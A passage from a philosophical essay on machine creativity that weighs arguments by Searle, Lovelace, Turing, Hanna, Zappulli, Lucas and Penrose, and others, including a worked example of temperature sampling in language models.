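Normally S and R are both 1. If S drops to 0 for a moment, Q becomes 1. If R drops to 0 for a moment, Q becomes 0. Once S and R are both back at 1, the circuit has two stable states, Q = 1 with P = 0 and Q = 0 with P = 1, and it stays in whichever one it was already in, so its output depends on earlier inputs. Engineers call this circuit a latch, and it serves as one bit of memory.

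With enough memory and a clock to keep the steps in order, NAND gates can carry out any procedure that any computer can, whatever the gates are made of. Searle repeats a joke by the philosopher Ned Block, who described gates that work using cats, mice and cheese. To complete the proof, Fletcher would therefore have to show that no computable procedure can amount to reasoning about causes. A list of what single gates do can't show this, just as a list of what single neurons do couldn't show that people are unable to reason about causes. Searle, who had no wish to defend thinking computers, found it obvious that a computer can simulate what a brain does, which doesn't help Fletcher's argument.

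This reply shows only that a machine made of logic gates can carry out any procedure that can be written down, which doesn't mean that anyone has found a procedure for writing *Middlemarch*.

Fletcher at least made a prediction that could turn out false. Language models now write short stories in which a lie on the first page causes a quarrel on the last, and they can explain why the quarrel happened. People disagree about how good these stories are, but if the proof were sound, it would rule out even mediocre stories with working plots.

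### A new use for an engine block

Other writers think the important difference is between machines and living things, whatever they are made of. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, base their version of this view on affordances, a term from psychology for what an environment offers an agent, whether helpful or harmful. A step affords climbing. A screwdriver is for tightening screws, but it also affords opening a can of paint, wedging a door and scraping putty off a window.

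They argue that nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, because the uses depend on what someone wants to do and what else is at hand. Nor can anyone deduce one use from another. You can use an engine block as a paperweight or crack a coconut on one of its corners, but you can't deduce the second use from the first. An algorithm, they say, works by deduction from categories that someone has set up beforehand. It can recombine these like Lego bricks, possibly into a huge number of arrangements, but it can't stop treating the bricks as bricks, as a child with scissors and sticky tape can. They conclude that "Algorithms cannot jury-rig," but that organisms can. For example, someone with a leaking ceiling might wrap a cork in a waxy rag, stuff it into the hole and hold it there with duct tape, without ever having listed this as a use for corks.

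Roli and colleagues attribute the difference to how organisms maintain themselves. A living thing makes and repairs the parts that keep it alive, so some things in its surroundings are good or bad for it. That gives it goals, and goals make some features of an object worth noticing. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, likewise argues that living systems can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves, whereas algorithms can't. This has little to do with carbon or silicon, since a silicon device that built and repaired itself in the same way would meet their requirement.

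Even if nobody can list all the uses of a thing, it doesn't follow that no algorithm can find a new one. People don't have a complete list either. How much a program's basic categories restrict it depends on what they are. If they are "paperweight" and "propulsion", it will never describe a use that involves coconuts. If they are the letters of the alphabet, it can in principle produce a description of any use that can be described in English. Roli and colleagues would call this mere recombination, but every sentence in their own paper is a recombination of letters too. The impossibility of a complete list is irrelevant to what matters, which is whether a program can find the good strings among the useless ones.

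Programmers don't have to supply the categories themselves, either. *World Models and Predictive Coding for Cognitive and Developmental Robotics* (2023) describes affordances as something an agent must learn for itself, and surveys techniques for doing this. Such a robot starts from raw sensor readings and has to work out which features matter. The survey counts extracting useful abstractions and representing the world as separate objects among the unsolved challenges. But contrary to how Roli and colleagues describe it, this is a research problem on which people can make progress.

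*How Organisms Come to Know the World* also denies that an algorithm's actions come from any history of its own internal organisation, because its inputs fully determine its outputs. A commenter in the forum thread *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World* objected that language models have plenty of such history, in the gigabytes of weights they acquire in training and the long stretch of text they can take into account when they reply. That seems right as far as memory goes. But this history doesn't give the model a body to keep alive, and Jaeger could say that this was the point all along. He would then need to show that a system must have something at stake to notice that a cork would fit a hole.

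The claim about jury-rigging is valuable because it can be tested. Roli and colleagues published it in January 2022 and described GPT-3 as the latest system of its kind. People can now ask a chatbot for odd uses of an engine block and get sensible answers that nobody listed for it in advance. A sceptic can fairly object that the chatbot was trained on accounts of people doing such things. A better test would have a robot fix a real leak with an unfamiliar object. Roli and colleagues cite the tool use of Caledonian crows as an example of what organisms can do, so if crows passed this test while robots kept failing it, that would be evidence for their claim.

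They extend the argument to mathematics, where they say that insight "is not algorithmic". They quote Andrew Wiles, who compared his work on Fermat's Last Theorem to stumbling around dark rooms until he found the light switch in each. This describes well what discovery is like for a mathematician, but we can't infer from it whether an algorithm could make the same discoveries. Machines have since proved hard theorems, whether or not they experience anything when they do.

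### The gourd

The philosopher Davide Andrea Zappulli reaches a similar conclusion in *Chinese philosophy exposes the limits of AI creativity* (November 2026), drawing on the *Zhuangzi*, a Chinese text from the Warring States period (475–221 BCE). In one story, the king of Wei gives Huizi a gourd that weighs more than a hundred pounds. Huizi tries to use it as a water container, but it is too heavy to lift. He splits it to make a ladle, but the ladle is too big to scoop anything, so he destroys it. His friend Zhuangzi asks why he didn't make it into a vessel and float on the rivers and lakes.

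In Zappulli's reading of the story, Huizi lacks creativity because he considers only the uses for gourds that his culture has taught him. The *Zhuangzi* describes the world as having a structure of its own but also as a "big clump" that people can carve up in different ways, much as they see different things in the same inkblot. On this view, being creative means seeing things in a new way. Zappulli contrasts this with Boden's account, in which people combine ideas they already have. He thinks language models do something very similar with words, but that seeing things in a new way requires a living body that interacts with the world and tries out different ways of grasping it. He therefore concludes that AI cannot be genuinely creative.

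The account of what went wrong with Huizi is persuasive, but the inference that creativity requires a living body is weaker, and the story itself counts against it. Zhuangzi never sees the gourd. Huizi, who had it in his hands, has already smashed it by the time Zhuangzi hears of it, so Zhuangzi gets the idea of a boat from a verbal description. Zappulli could answer that this idea depends on a lifetime of seeing gourds and rivers, and it probably does. But this shows that perceiving things is one way to acquire the knowledge the idea requires, not that it is the only way or that the perceiver has to be alive, since a robot with cameras and hands also interacts with the world.

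If Zappulli means that machines won't think of the boat, we can test that by giving them gourds, or descriptions of gourds. If he means that the boat wouldn't count as a creative idea unless a living thing had thought of it, then nothing a machine suggests can be evidence for or against his claim.

### Hanna's conditions

Robert Hanna, another philosopher, builds the living body into his definition. Hanna (2023), in *Creative Rage Against the Computing Machine*, gives ten conditions that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient for what he calls authentic human creativity. Three of them concern what kind of thing can create:

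- **Organicity.** Creativity must be an organic process, which for Hanna means one that organises itself, has a natural purpose, stays away from thermodynamic equilibrium and can't run backwards in time.
- **Anti-mechanism.** No machine can perform it, and no digital computer in particular. Hanna presents this as a consequence of organicity.
- **Uncomputability.** If creativity performs a mathematical function, the function must be one that no algorithm can compute. This is supposed to follow from anti-mechanism.

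Some of the requirements under organicity don't exclude much. A running computer is also far from equilibrium, since it draws power and gives off heat, and it can't run backwards either. Hanna uses "organic" so broadly that it covers the whole universe from the Big Bang onward, though he doesn't think that everything in the universe is an organism. That leaves self-organisation and natural purpose to separate machines from people, and here he needs a sharp line that not all biologists recognise. Levin (2026), in *Ingressing Minds*, rejects physicalism and finds the usual computational views of living things insufficient, but he also calls the distinctions between organisms and machines artificial. He proposes that non-physical patterns shape both natural and engineered bodies, to varying degrees. His proposal is highly speculative, but it shows that someone can think minds involve much more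 than computation without ruling out machines.

Another of Hanna's conditions is that creativity must turn its materials into something categorically better. His friend Mark Pittenger knew a painter who worked from photographs of irises, and both the irises and the photographs were already beautiful. Pittenger asked whether the painting had to be better than the flowers. In *More Creative Rage Against the Computing Machine*, Hanna answered that the painting has to improve only on the unordered heap of everything the painter started with, including the canvas, the paints, the photographs and the painter's memories. A heap of beautiful things isn't itself beautiful. This answers Pittenger's question, but it makes the condition easier for machines to meet. An image generator also starts from a mass of unordered material and produces a single picture, and some of its pictures are plainly better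 than the heap.

Hanna denies that any machine could do this even in principle. His examples, in the same essay, are Marcel Duchamp's *Fountain* (1917), a urinal that Duchamp signed "R. Mutt", and Andy Warhol's *Brillo Boxes* (1964). A factory made the urinal, but only Duchamp could make it into art, because he was working on the art world of his time as well as on the object. Hanna argues that machines operate within a social context but have no direct access to it. As an object, though, *Fountain* hardly differs from the other urinals made on the same production line. If a machine picked out a urinal, gave it a title and sent it to an exhibition with a witty letter about the state of contemporary art, Hanna could still deny that it had access to the art world, and it is hard to think of anything the machine might produce that would change his mind.

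The uncomputability condition seems easier to check because it involves mathematics. Hanna says discovering proofs can be authentic creativity when the formal system is undecidable, and he gives Gödel's incompleteness theorems as a paradigm case of creative proof. A system is undecidable if no algorithm can correctly determine, for every statement, whether it has a proof. Standard first-order logic, the logic of "all" and "some", is undecidable.

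Undecidability doesn't prevent an algorithm from finding the proofs that exist. A proof is a finite string of symbols, and a program can check mechanically whether each step obeys the rules. The program can therefore go through all strings in order of length and check each one. If the statement has a proof, the program will reach it after a finite number of steps, and this includes formal proofs of Gödel's own theorems. If there is no proof, the program may run forever. No algorithm can always tell in advance that the search is hopeless, so we can't settle every question by algorithm.

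This search is impractical because it could easily outlast the sun, but Hanna's claim is about what computation can do in principle, and in principle the search is enough. In practice, AI systems have found proofs using far better methods. Hanna could reply that a machine's proof isn't authentic creativity because no living thing found it. He takes the same position on literature, where nothing a chatbot writes can qualify, however great the novel. That reply is consistent with his definition, but it excludes machines because he made being organic a condition at the start, and the mathematics plays no part in excluding them.

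## Does following a program rule out creativity?

Hanna excluded machines by requiring creators to be organic. A more common objection is that a computer follows a program, and carrying out instructions doesn't seem like creating anything. This objection applies whatever the computer is made of, so it would also apply to one that ran a program but was built from living neurons or from Block's cats and mice.

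People usually trace the objection to Ada Lovelace's remark that the Analytical Engine had no pretensions to originate anything. The remark comes from Menabrea and Lovelace's *Sketch of the Analytical Engine invented by Charles Babbage, Esq*. Babbage lectured on his design in Turin in 1840, and Luigi Menabrea published an account of the lectures in French in 1842. Lovelace translated it the next year and added long notes. In the last, Note G, she wanted to prevent exaggerated ideas of what the engine could do. She wrote that people tend to overrate a new thing at first and then undervalue it when it disappoints them.

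### What Lovelace wrote

Her next sentence was "It can do whatever we know how to order it to perform." Many people remember it with an added "only". Franceschelli and Musolesi (2021), in *Creativity and Machine Learning*, quote her as writing that the engine "can only do" what we know how to order. Without the "only", the sentence is a fairly generous description of a machine that nobody had yet built. Lovelace states the limit immediately afterwards, saying that the engine can follow mathematical analysis but has "no power of anticipating" any truths.

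Lovelace still expected a lot from the Analytical Engine. In Note A she suggested that it might compose elaborate pieces of music if someone could express the relations between pitches in a suitable form. In Note F she pointed out that we could invent arbitrary laws for a series and have the engine deduce results we might not otherwise have thought to obtain, though she doubted this would be much more than a philosophical amusement.

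Her main example in Note G shows how someone can know every instruction and still not know the result. It is a procedure for computing the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that turns up in many formulas. Her general equation gives each number in terms of the earlier ones. The simplest case is

0 = −1/6 + B₁

so B₁ is 1/6. The next case is

0 = −3/10 + 2B₁ + B₃

so B₃ is 3/10 − 1/3, or −1/30. (Lovelace used only odd subscripts. Modern authors call these numbers B₂ and B₄.) The series of computations has no end, so the engine could in principle have gone on to numbers that no human being had ever worked out. Lovelace thought this was one of its great advantages. We need to know which operations to perform, but we don't need to have performed them.

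At least three objections go under her name:

- A machine can do only what its program allows.
- A machine originates nothing.
- The credit for what a machine produces belongs to its programmer.

A machine can do only what its program allows, but this rules out very little. For example, a program that can print any sequence of letters allows every poem in English. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* points out that people, too, can do only what their biology and genes permit. It is hard to say whether the limits of a sufficiently complex and fast program would differ in kind from ours.

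The claim about credit is convincing for the Bernoulli numbers. Lovelace set out the equation and the order of the operations, and the engine had only to do the arithmetic. *Reading Note G* treats her notes as a picture of co-authorship between people and machines, and connects them with the history of nineteenth-century clerical work. The comparison with clerks supports the objection, since nobody credits a clerk who fills in a table with discovering the formula behind it. But credit comes in degrees. A music teacher deserves some of the credit for a pupil's first fugue, but would deserve all of it only if the teacher had supplied everything that makes the fugue good. How much credit a programmer deserves likewise depends on what the programmer supplied, and finding that out requires examining the particular program.

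That leaves the claim that machines originate nothing, which is the one Alan Turing tried to answer.

### Turing on surprise and teaching

Turing (1950) thought that Lovelace had lacked evidence that a machine could originate anything, which doesn't show that no machine could. He added that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any other digital machine, including one that originated things, if such a machine is possible.

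Turing then asked who could be certain that their own original work wasn't simply the growth of "the seed planted in him by teaching", or the result of following well-known principles. This is the parity reply again, applied to teaching instead of matter. Poets get their language, their verse forms and most of their ideas of what a poem should do from other people. If depending on others ruled out originality, no poet would be original. Turing's question doesn't show that a machine is original, though.

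Turing's best-known reply is that machines often surprised him. He admitted that this was because he calculated hurriedly. He would assume that the voltage at one point was the same as at another, forget the assumption, and then be surprised by the result.

Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci criticized the reply in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they called it "mysterious" at best and "incompetent" at worst. They argued that computers surprise us because we aren't clever or careful enough, or because the hardware has gone wrong, and that none of this means the computer has originated something.

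They are right that surprise isn't enough, and Turing's own paper contains a good example, although he used it to make a different point. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another one, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its answers to predict the next. Nobody would call those answers creative, even though every one would be a surprise. Hertzmann's *What is Creativity?* gives another example, the Mandelbrot set. To draw it, a computer takes each point c on a plane, starts with z = 0 and repeatedly replaces z with z² + c, then colours the point according to whether and how fast z grows. These few lines of code produce endlessly intricate pictures that nobody could have foreseen from the equation.

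Turing's better argument about surprise was that people who say a result was already in the program assume that anyone who grasps a fact grasps all its consequences at once. He called this a fallacy to which philosophers and mathematicians are especially prone, and blamed it for the idea that working out consequences has no merit. Euclid's theorems were "in" his axioms in the same sense, and we still credit the people who proved them. So we can't conclude that a machine contributed nothing just because its program and input determine the output.

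The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends Turing in another way. In one ordinary sense, people originate something nearly every time they talk, because they produce new sentences that suit the circumstances. Language models now do this too. Anyone who denies that the models originate anything must therefore mean something more demanding by "originate" than saying something new and apt.

Turing returned to Lovelace's objection at the end of the paper, when he discussed learning. He first compared an idea put into a machine to a hammer striking a piano string, which sounds briefly and then falls silent. He then described an atomic pile large enough for one neutron to set off a disturbance that keeps growing. Some human minds, he suggested, are like that pile and produce a whole theory from one idea, and he asked whether a machine could be like that too. He admitted that this was no argument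 and called it a recitation "tending to produce belief".

Turing proposed writing a program that imitated a child's mind and then educating it. He predicted that the machine's teacher would often know little about what was happening inside it. He thought this made it strange to say that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do.

Turing argued that a machine can learn even though its rules of operation, which determine how it will behave whatever happens to it, never change. He said that learning changes only less fundamental rules, and he compared this to the Constitution of the United States. Congress can pass and repeal laws for two centuries under the same rules about how to pass laws.

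Some theories connect creativity with changing the rules. Boden's transformational creativity involves such a change, and *Under What Conditions Can a Machine Be Called Genuinely Creative?* similarly requires a capacity to transform the conditions under which new things can emerge. A program can change rules while still following rules, as Bundy (1994) explained in *What is the difference between real creativity and mere novelty?* If it stores the rules of a style or a mathematical theory as data, it can apply a second set of rules to change them, for example by deleting one axiom and adding another. Transforming a space of ideas is then the same sort of operation as exploring one, but applied to the rules that define the space.

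Bundy didn't think this made creativity easy. Anyone can delete an axiom of group theory at random, but the resulting theory will probably have few interesting theorems and no applications. He suggested that "real" creativity might involve reasoning about one's own methods while using them, as mathematicians do when they look for a new way to approach a problem. He had been trying to program some of this, but he suspected that no purely computational definition of creativity would succeed, because the word covers parts of many different processes.

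### A Spanish poem by someone who knows no Spanish

A critic may say that however much a program changes its own rules, it doesn't understand what it says. Searle's Chinese Room (1980) is the best-known argument for this. Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man looks up the symbols by their shapes, follows the rules and passes out other symbols, which are excellent answers. The people outside think that someone in the room understands Chinese, but the man understands none of it. Searle argues that the man is doing everything a computer does when it runs a program, and concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

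In *The Creative Mind*, Boden called the Chinese Room argument, as applied to creativity, the empty-program argument. According to this argument, a program only moves symbols around, and the symbols mean nothing to the computer. If creating something requires understanding it, then no computer is creative just because of the program it runs. Rapaport (2025) notes in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test* that some people now accept that language models have passed Turing's test but use the Chinese Room argument to deny that the models are intelligent.

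Hertzmann, a computer scientist who also paints, adapted the story. In his version, you hire someone who knows no Spanish to produce a Spanish poem by following very specific rules to the letter. The rules may be complicated and involve rolling dice. The poem is wonderful, and readers praise its originality. Hertzmann expects most people to say that the worker is not creative, and he thinks that computers work in exactly this way.

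Hertzmann is surely right about the worker. But the worker corresponds to the computer's processor, and hardly anyone thinks the processor is the poet. Critics of Searle have made the systems reply from the start: what might understand is the whole system of man, rule book, symbols and notes. In Hertzmann's example, that system is the worker together with the rules and the dice. The worker's ignorance of Spanish doesn't settle whether the system is creative, just as one neuron's ignorance doesn't settle whether a poet is.

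Searle answered that the man could memorise the whole rule book and work outdoors. He would then contain the entire system and still not understand Chinese. Suppose he memorises a strong chess program whose rules are in a code that never mentions chess. He performs the calculations in his head and announces strings of digits, which someone else turns into moves. He can't tell a knight from a bishop, yet he wins, and any explanation of why he wins has to mention the chess strategy in the program. The example shows only that a system can have an ability that the person running it knows nothing about. Searle could reply that playing chess well doesn't require understanding either. The example rarely persuades people who already doubt that programs understand anything.

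Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Boden's Reply* summarises two replies by Boden. The first was that a brain doesn't understand English any more than an eye sees an apple. The person does both, so it is a mistake to look for understanding in the part that does the processing. The second was that the man in the room must at least understand the English in his rule book. She took this to show that running a program involves a minimal kind of meaning, because a program is more than a pattern of empty symbols. The first reply is more useful, because understanding an instruction like "when you see this squiggle, write that one" falls far short of understanding a poem.

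Suppose the worker's rules are those of a language model with 100 billion adjustable numbers, and that producing one word uses each number in one multiplication and one addition. At one operation per second, without sleep, the worker would need over 6,000 years for each word and more than 600,000 years for a sonnet of about a hundred words. This doesn't refute Searle's argument, which doesn't depend on speed. But people who feel sure that there is nothing in the room except an employee are usually imagining a much shorter rulebook.

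The phrase "following instructions" may also be misleading. Turing distinguished rules of conduct, such as "Stop if you see red lights", which people can be aware of and act on, from laws of behaviour, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak", which just describe what happens. The worker in Hertzmann's story reads rules and obeys them. A processor doesn't read anything, and its circuits change more in the way that a pinched person squeaks. In a language model, moreover, the instructions at that level specify which numbers to multiply, and none of them specifies comparing the moon to a lantern. A poet's neurons also behave in regular ways, but nobody concludes that the poet is obeying them.

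Hertzmann's partial answer is that people who say "we're just computers" are confusing two very different notions of computing, and that human and artificial intelligence differ in nearly every layer, from biology to cultural history. He says that hummingbirds and helicopters can both hover, but a helicopter is a poor model of how a hummingbird works. That is a good reason not to use language models as a theory of the human mind. Whether the comparison also helps him on creativity depends on whether being creative is more like hovering, which very different things can do, or more like being a bird, which depends on what kind of thing something is.

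His story raises the question of who wrote the rules. If a Spanish poet designed them to produce this particular poem, the poet wrote it and the worker was a sort of typist. If the rules can produce thousands of different good poems, their author seems more like a teacher than the writer of any one poem. If nobody wrote the rules, we can deny that the worker is creative and still not know who, if anyone, is.

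### The Lovelace Test

Bringsjord and colleagues also cared about who was behind the output. They complained that the Turing Test encourages trickery. The builders of conversational programs know all too well that they have only tried to fool people, even when the people are convinced. So they proposed to ask the builders instead. As Franceschelli and Musolesi set it out, the Lovelace Test applies to a system A built by a designer H. The system passes if it meets all three of these conditions, and otherwise it fails:

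1. A outputs o.
2. This output is the result of processes that A can repeat, and not of a fluke hardware error.
3. H, or someone with H's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how A produced o by appeal to A's architecture, knowledge-base and core functions.

The output might be a story or a proof. An example quoted by the blogger tra38, in *The Lovelace Test Responds*, shows why the second condition is needed. A robot in a car factory is supposed to put the spare tyre in the boot but fixes it to the bumper by mistake. Some designers see this and think of a new type of car, half saloon and half off-road vehicle, but nobody would credit the robot with the idea.

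The third condition matters most. The designer may study the code and the stored knowledge for as long as necessary. If the designer can then say "it wrote that line because I gave it this template", the machine fails. This is a serious attempt to say what Lovelace's word "originate" might mean. It also rules out surprises that come from carelessness, since a careful look afterwards would explain them.

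Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, reports the objection that no machine can pass the original Lovelace Test, because anyone with the resources to build the system could, given enough time, also explain what it did. Even a learning system would fail, since its designer could work out what data had led to the output.

Whether this is right depends on what counts as an explanation. The designer of a digital program can in principle record every step it takes, including any random numbers it uses. If that record counts as an explanation, no digital program can pass the test, whatever it produces. If the explanation has to be one that a person can follow, some machines can pass, but the result then depends on the person. For example, two designers might write identical programs that produce the same story. If the first designer kept good notes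 and can explain the story, but the second threw the program together and can't, only the second designer's program passes.

That is a strange result for a test of creativity, and the same problem arises with the poet who would stop being creative once neuroscientists explained the poem. In a thesis on computational creativity, Fernandez writes that spelling out the procedure that produced a creative result narrows the gap in our understanding, but that the result might still be something more than the procedure.

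The test is better as evidence than as a definition. Designers are in the best position to recognise their own tricks, so if a machine writes a good story and its designer can't find where the good parts came from, the designer probably didn't put them there. That is a reason not to credit the designer, but it isn't yet a reason to credit the machine, since Turing's program for sixteen-figure numbers could also baffle someone who had lost the code.

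Riedl's replacement drops the designer altogether. A human evaluator asks for a type of work and sets conditions in ordinary language, such as a love story in which aliens carry off the boy and the girl teams up with a talking cat to save the world. A referee checks that the request would be reasonable for an average person. The agent passes if the evaluator is satisfied that the work meets the conditions, and it doesn't have to be any better than an unskilled person could manage. Evaluators add one condition at a time until the agent fails, and its score is the average over all evaluators of the number of the test it first failed. An agent that first fails at tests 4, 6 and 8 scores 6. (Riedl describes the score as the mean number of challenges passed, which would be 5, but nothing much depends on this.)

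In 2014, Riedl wrote that no existing story generator could pass his test. Chatbots now write the story with the talking cat when asked. But passing the test can't answer Lovelace's objection, because someone who believes that machines originate nothing will still say so no matter how many conditions the story meets.

### When nobody wrote the rules

In 1843, the person who designed a procedure also knew its rules. With machine learning, that is no longer the case. The engineers who build a language model write a program containing billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and usually start them at random values. The program takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each word that could come next. (Strictly, models work with tokens, which are often only parts of words.) The training procedure calculates how a small change in each weight would have affected the probability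 of the word that actually came next, then nudges every weight in the direction that would have raised that probability. It repeats this for an enormous amount of text.

The engineers chose the form of the calculation, the training procedure and, broadly, the text, but they didn't choose the weights, which make the difference between a model that can write a sonnet and one that prints gibberish. Lovelace said that the engine could do whatever we know how to order it to perform. Nobody knows how to write down the steps for producing a good sonnet, but the engineers do know how to order a computer to learn from sonnets that people have written.

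This weakens the claim that all the credit belongs to the programmer, who may be unable to write verse. *Self-recognition in conversational agents* (2020) uses a similar idea to compare training methods. In supervised learning, experts label the examples, so the power lies with the experts. Generative models can learn without labels, and therefore without such experts, which brings them closer to passing the Lovelace Test. The paper also requires that the system be able to distinguish itself from its creator and claim to have originated its idea. A chatbot can easily print such a claim, so this requirement means little without a way to tell whether the claim is more than words.

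A sceptic who accepts that the programmer didn't write the sonnet can still credit it to the thousands of poets in the training data. This is clearly right when a model reproduces one of their lines. It is less clear when the line is new, since human poets also learned from other poets, as Turing's remark about teaching suggests. The sceptic needs to identify a difference between learning from poems and adjusting weights to fit them, other than that the first happens in a person.

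Franceschelli and Musolesi suggest that generative models are trained to produce data as similar as possible to their training data, whereas creativity requires something new. This is a real worry for a model trained only to predict text, but engineers can change the training goal. Franceschelli and Musolesi describe a system with two models, an Audience and a Composer. The Audience learns from ordinary text to predict what comes next. The Composer learns from jokes and also receives the Audience's predictions, so it can learn when to follow them and when to depart from them. Other researchers have rewarded programs for finding patterns that a second program can't yet predict but can learn to predict. A program trained this way still does exactly what its code and weights determine, but its training goal no longer favours imitation alone.

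### Choosing the next word

Once training is over, the model still has to pick words, and people often look for its creativity in the element of chance at this step. Suppose that a poem has reached "The moon was a" and, to keep the numbers small, that the model considers only three words. It gives "lantern" a score of 2, "coin" a score of 1 and "fishhook" a score of 0. It turns these scores into probabilities with the formula

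probability of a word = e^(score/T) ÷ (the sum of e^(score/T) over all the words)

where e is about 2.718 and T is a setting called the temperature. At temperature 1, the three exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1. They add up to 11.11, so the probability of "lantern" is 7.39 ÷ 11.11, or about 0.67. At temperature 2, the program first halves the scores to 1, 0.5 and 0. The exponentials are now about 2.72, 1.65 and 1, and they add up to 5.37.

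| Next word | Score | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| lantern | 2 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| coin | 1 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| fishhook | 0 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

(The last column adds up to 1.01 because of rounding.) The program then draws a word at random using these probabilities. Raising the temperature makes "fishhook" about twice as likely. The effect is larger over a whole line. If the same three scores came up at each of ten steps, the program would pick the highest-scoring word every time in roughly 2 lines in 100 at temperature 1, but in only about 1 in 1,000 at temperature 2. Near temperature 0, it would almost always pick the highest-scoring word.

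So the same model can write many different poems from the same opening, and nobody, including its designers, can predict which one it will write. This answers the complaint that a program must always do the same thing. But the formula uses only the scores and the temperature, so a higher temperature makes unlikely words more likely whether they are brilliant or silly. If a nonsensical word with the same score of 0 replaced "fishhook", its probability would also rise from 0.09 to 0.19. Franceschelli and Musolesi make a similar point about an older type of image generator, whose random sampling explores possible pictures but doesn't guarantee that any of them will be valuable, new or surprising.

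Turing thought it was probably wise to include a random element in a learning machine, because chance is useful in a search. His example was to find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. A machine can try the numbers in order from 51, or pick them at random until one works. He thought random choice was better when there were many satisfactory solutions. His puzzle has only one, 81, so the orderly method does better here, finding it on the 31st attempt. Both methods only supply candidates, so the search also needs a way to recognise the answer.

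In a language model, much of that work takes place before the random draw. "Fishhook" is a possible choice because training gave it a score of 0 and not, say, −15, and that score reflects what the model learned about moons, shapes and metaphors. A program can also write several drafts, compare them and revise the best one. Any creativity in the process is more likely to lie in how the program scores words and judges drafts than in the draw. A sceptic can say that scoring and judging are just more arithmetic, but that objection applies to every program, not just those that use temperature.

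### Lucas and Penrose on mathematical insight

The philosopher John Lucas, in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose, in books from 1989 onwards, argued that mathematicians can do something that no program can. They relied on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931, which applies to any formal system that includes enough arithmetic and whose proofs a computer could check. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence, G, that in effect means "this system cannot prove G". If the system is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, then it can't prove G, so G is true.

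Suppose someone claims that a program captures everything a mathematician can do. The program's proofs form a system of this kind, with its own sentence G. Lucas and Penrose say that the program can't prove G, but the mathematician can see that it is true. So the mathematician isn't equivalent to that program or, by the same argument, to any other. If they are right, mathematical insight is one kind of creative thinking that goes beyond following a program.

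The main reply is that the mathematician has seen only that *if* the system is consistent, then G is true. The system can prove that much itself. To assert G, the mathematician has to know that the system is consistent. Assuming consistency may be reasonable for a simple system that people have studied for a century. It is much less reasonable for a program complicated enough to match a whole human mind, which nobody could survey. Even experts misjudge simple systems. The logician Gottlob Frege thought his basic laws of arithmetic were secure until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902, pointing out that they led to a contradiction.

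Turing considered an argument of this type in 1950, before either of them. He accepted that for any given machine there are questions it can't answer correctly, but said nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of such limits. He also noted that we can outdo only one machine at a time this way, since another machine might answer the question that defeated the first.

In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley constructed a sentence that poses roughly the same problem for Lucas as G does for a formal system: "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. Everyone else can see that it is true and say so, but that is no reason to think they have more mathematical insight than Lucas. Most theorems that mathematicians admire are also unlike G, because they have proofs in standard systems. Programs have now found such proofs for several famous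 open problems.

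## The case for judging creativity by results

A mathematician who wants to check one of those proofs needs only the proof, and doesn't have to know what found it. Critics of the argument from physical nature think we should judge creativity in much the same way, by looking at the work. They bring three charges against people who look at the machine instead:

- **Irrelevance.** Creativity is an ability, and performance is what shows an ability, so it doesn't matter what the performer is.
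- **Double standard.** Nobody inspects a poet's neurons before calling a poem creative, so nobody should demand the equivalent from a machine.
- **Immunity to evidence.** If no output could ever count in a machine's favour, the argument has settled the matter by definition.

### Jefferson's sonnet

The dispute goes back to *The mind of mechanical man*, a lecture by the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson (1949). He refused to agree that a machine could equal a brain until one wrote a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and not by "the chance fall ...". The machine would also have to know that it had written it. He thought no mechanism could feel pleasure at its successes or grief when its valves fused. It could at most signal such feelings artificially, which he called "an easy contrivance".

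Turing answered Jefferson in 1950. He argued that if the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be the machine, then the only way to be sure another person thinks is to be that person. This is solipsism, and Turing was certain that Jefferson didn't want to accept it. In practice we don't argue about whether other people think, because we follow what Turing called the "polite convention" that everyone does.

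Turing suggested giving the machine a viva voce, the oral exam that teachers use to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it parrot fashion. He imagined a machine whose sonnet begins with Shakespeare's comparison to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, and that Mr Pickwick wouldn't mind the comparison. The machine replies that people who speak of a winter's day mean a typical one. Turing thought that if the answers stayed this good, Jefferson would no longer call the machine an "easy contrivance", a phrase Turing took to mean something like a machine that plays a recording of someone reading a sonnet.

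Language models can now discuss their own poems in this way. Jefferson could admit this and still ask whether they feel anything, without becoming a solipsist. We have at least two reasons to think that other people have feelings: they behave as we do, and they have brains like ours. A machine that passes the viva gives us only the first reason. Our evidence that the machine has feelings is therefore weaker than our evidence that a poet does, but this doesn't show that the machine feels nothing.

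Jefferson also overlooked processes that involve neither felt emotion nor chance, such as trying out images and rejecting the ones that don't fit. The two sides disagree about whether such a process is enough for creativity, and calling the alternative to emotion "chance" hides that disagreement.

### Irrelevance

In 2004 Boden defined creativity as an ability, and we normally find out about abilities by watching people use them. For example, watching someone in a pool is a better test of whether they can swim than examining their muscles.

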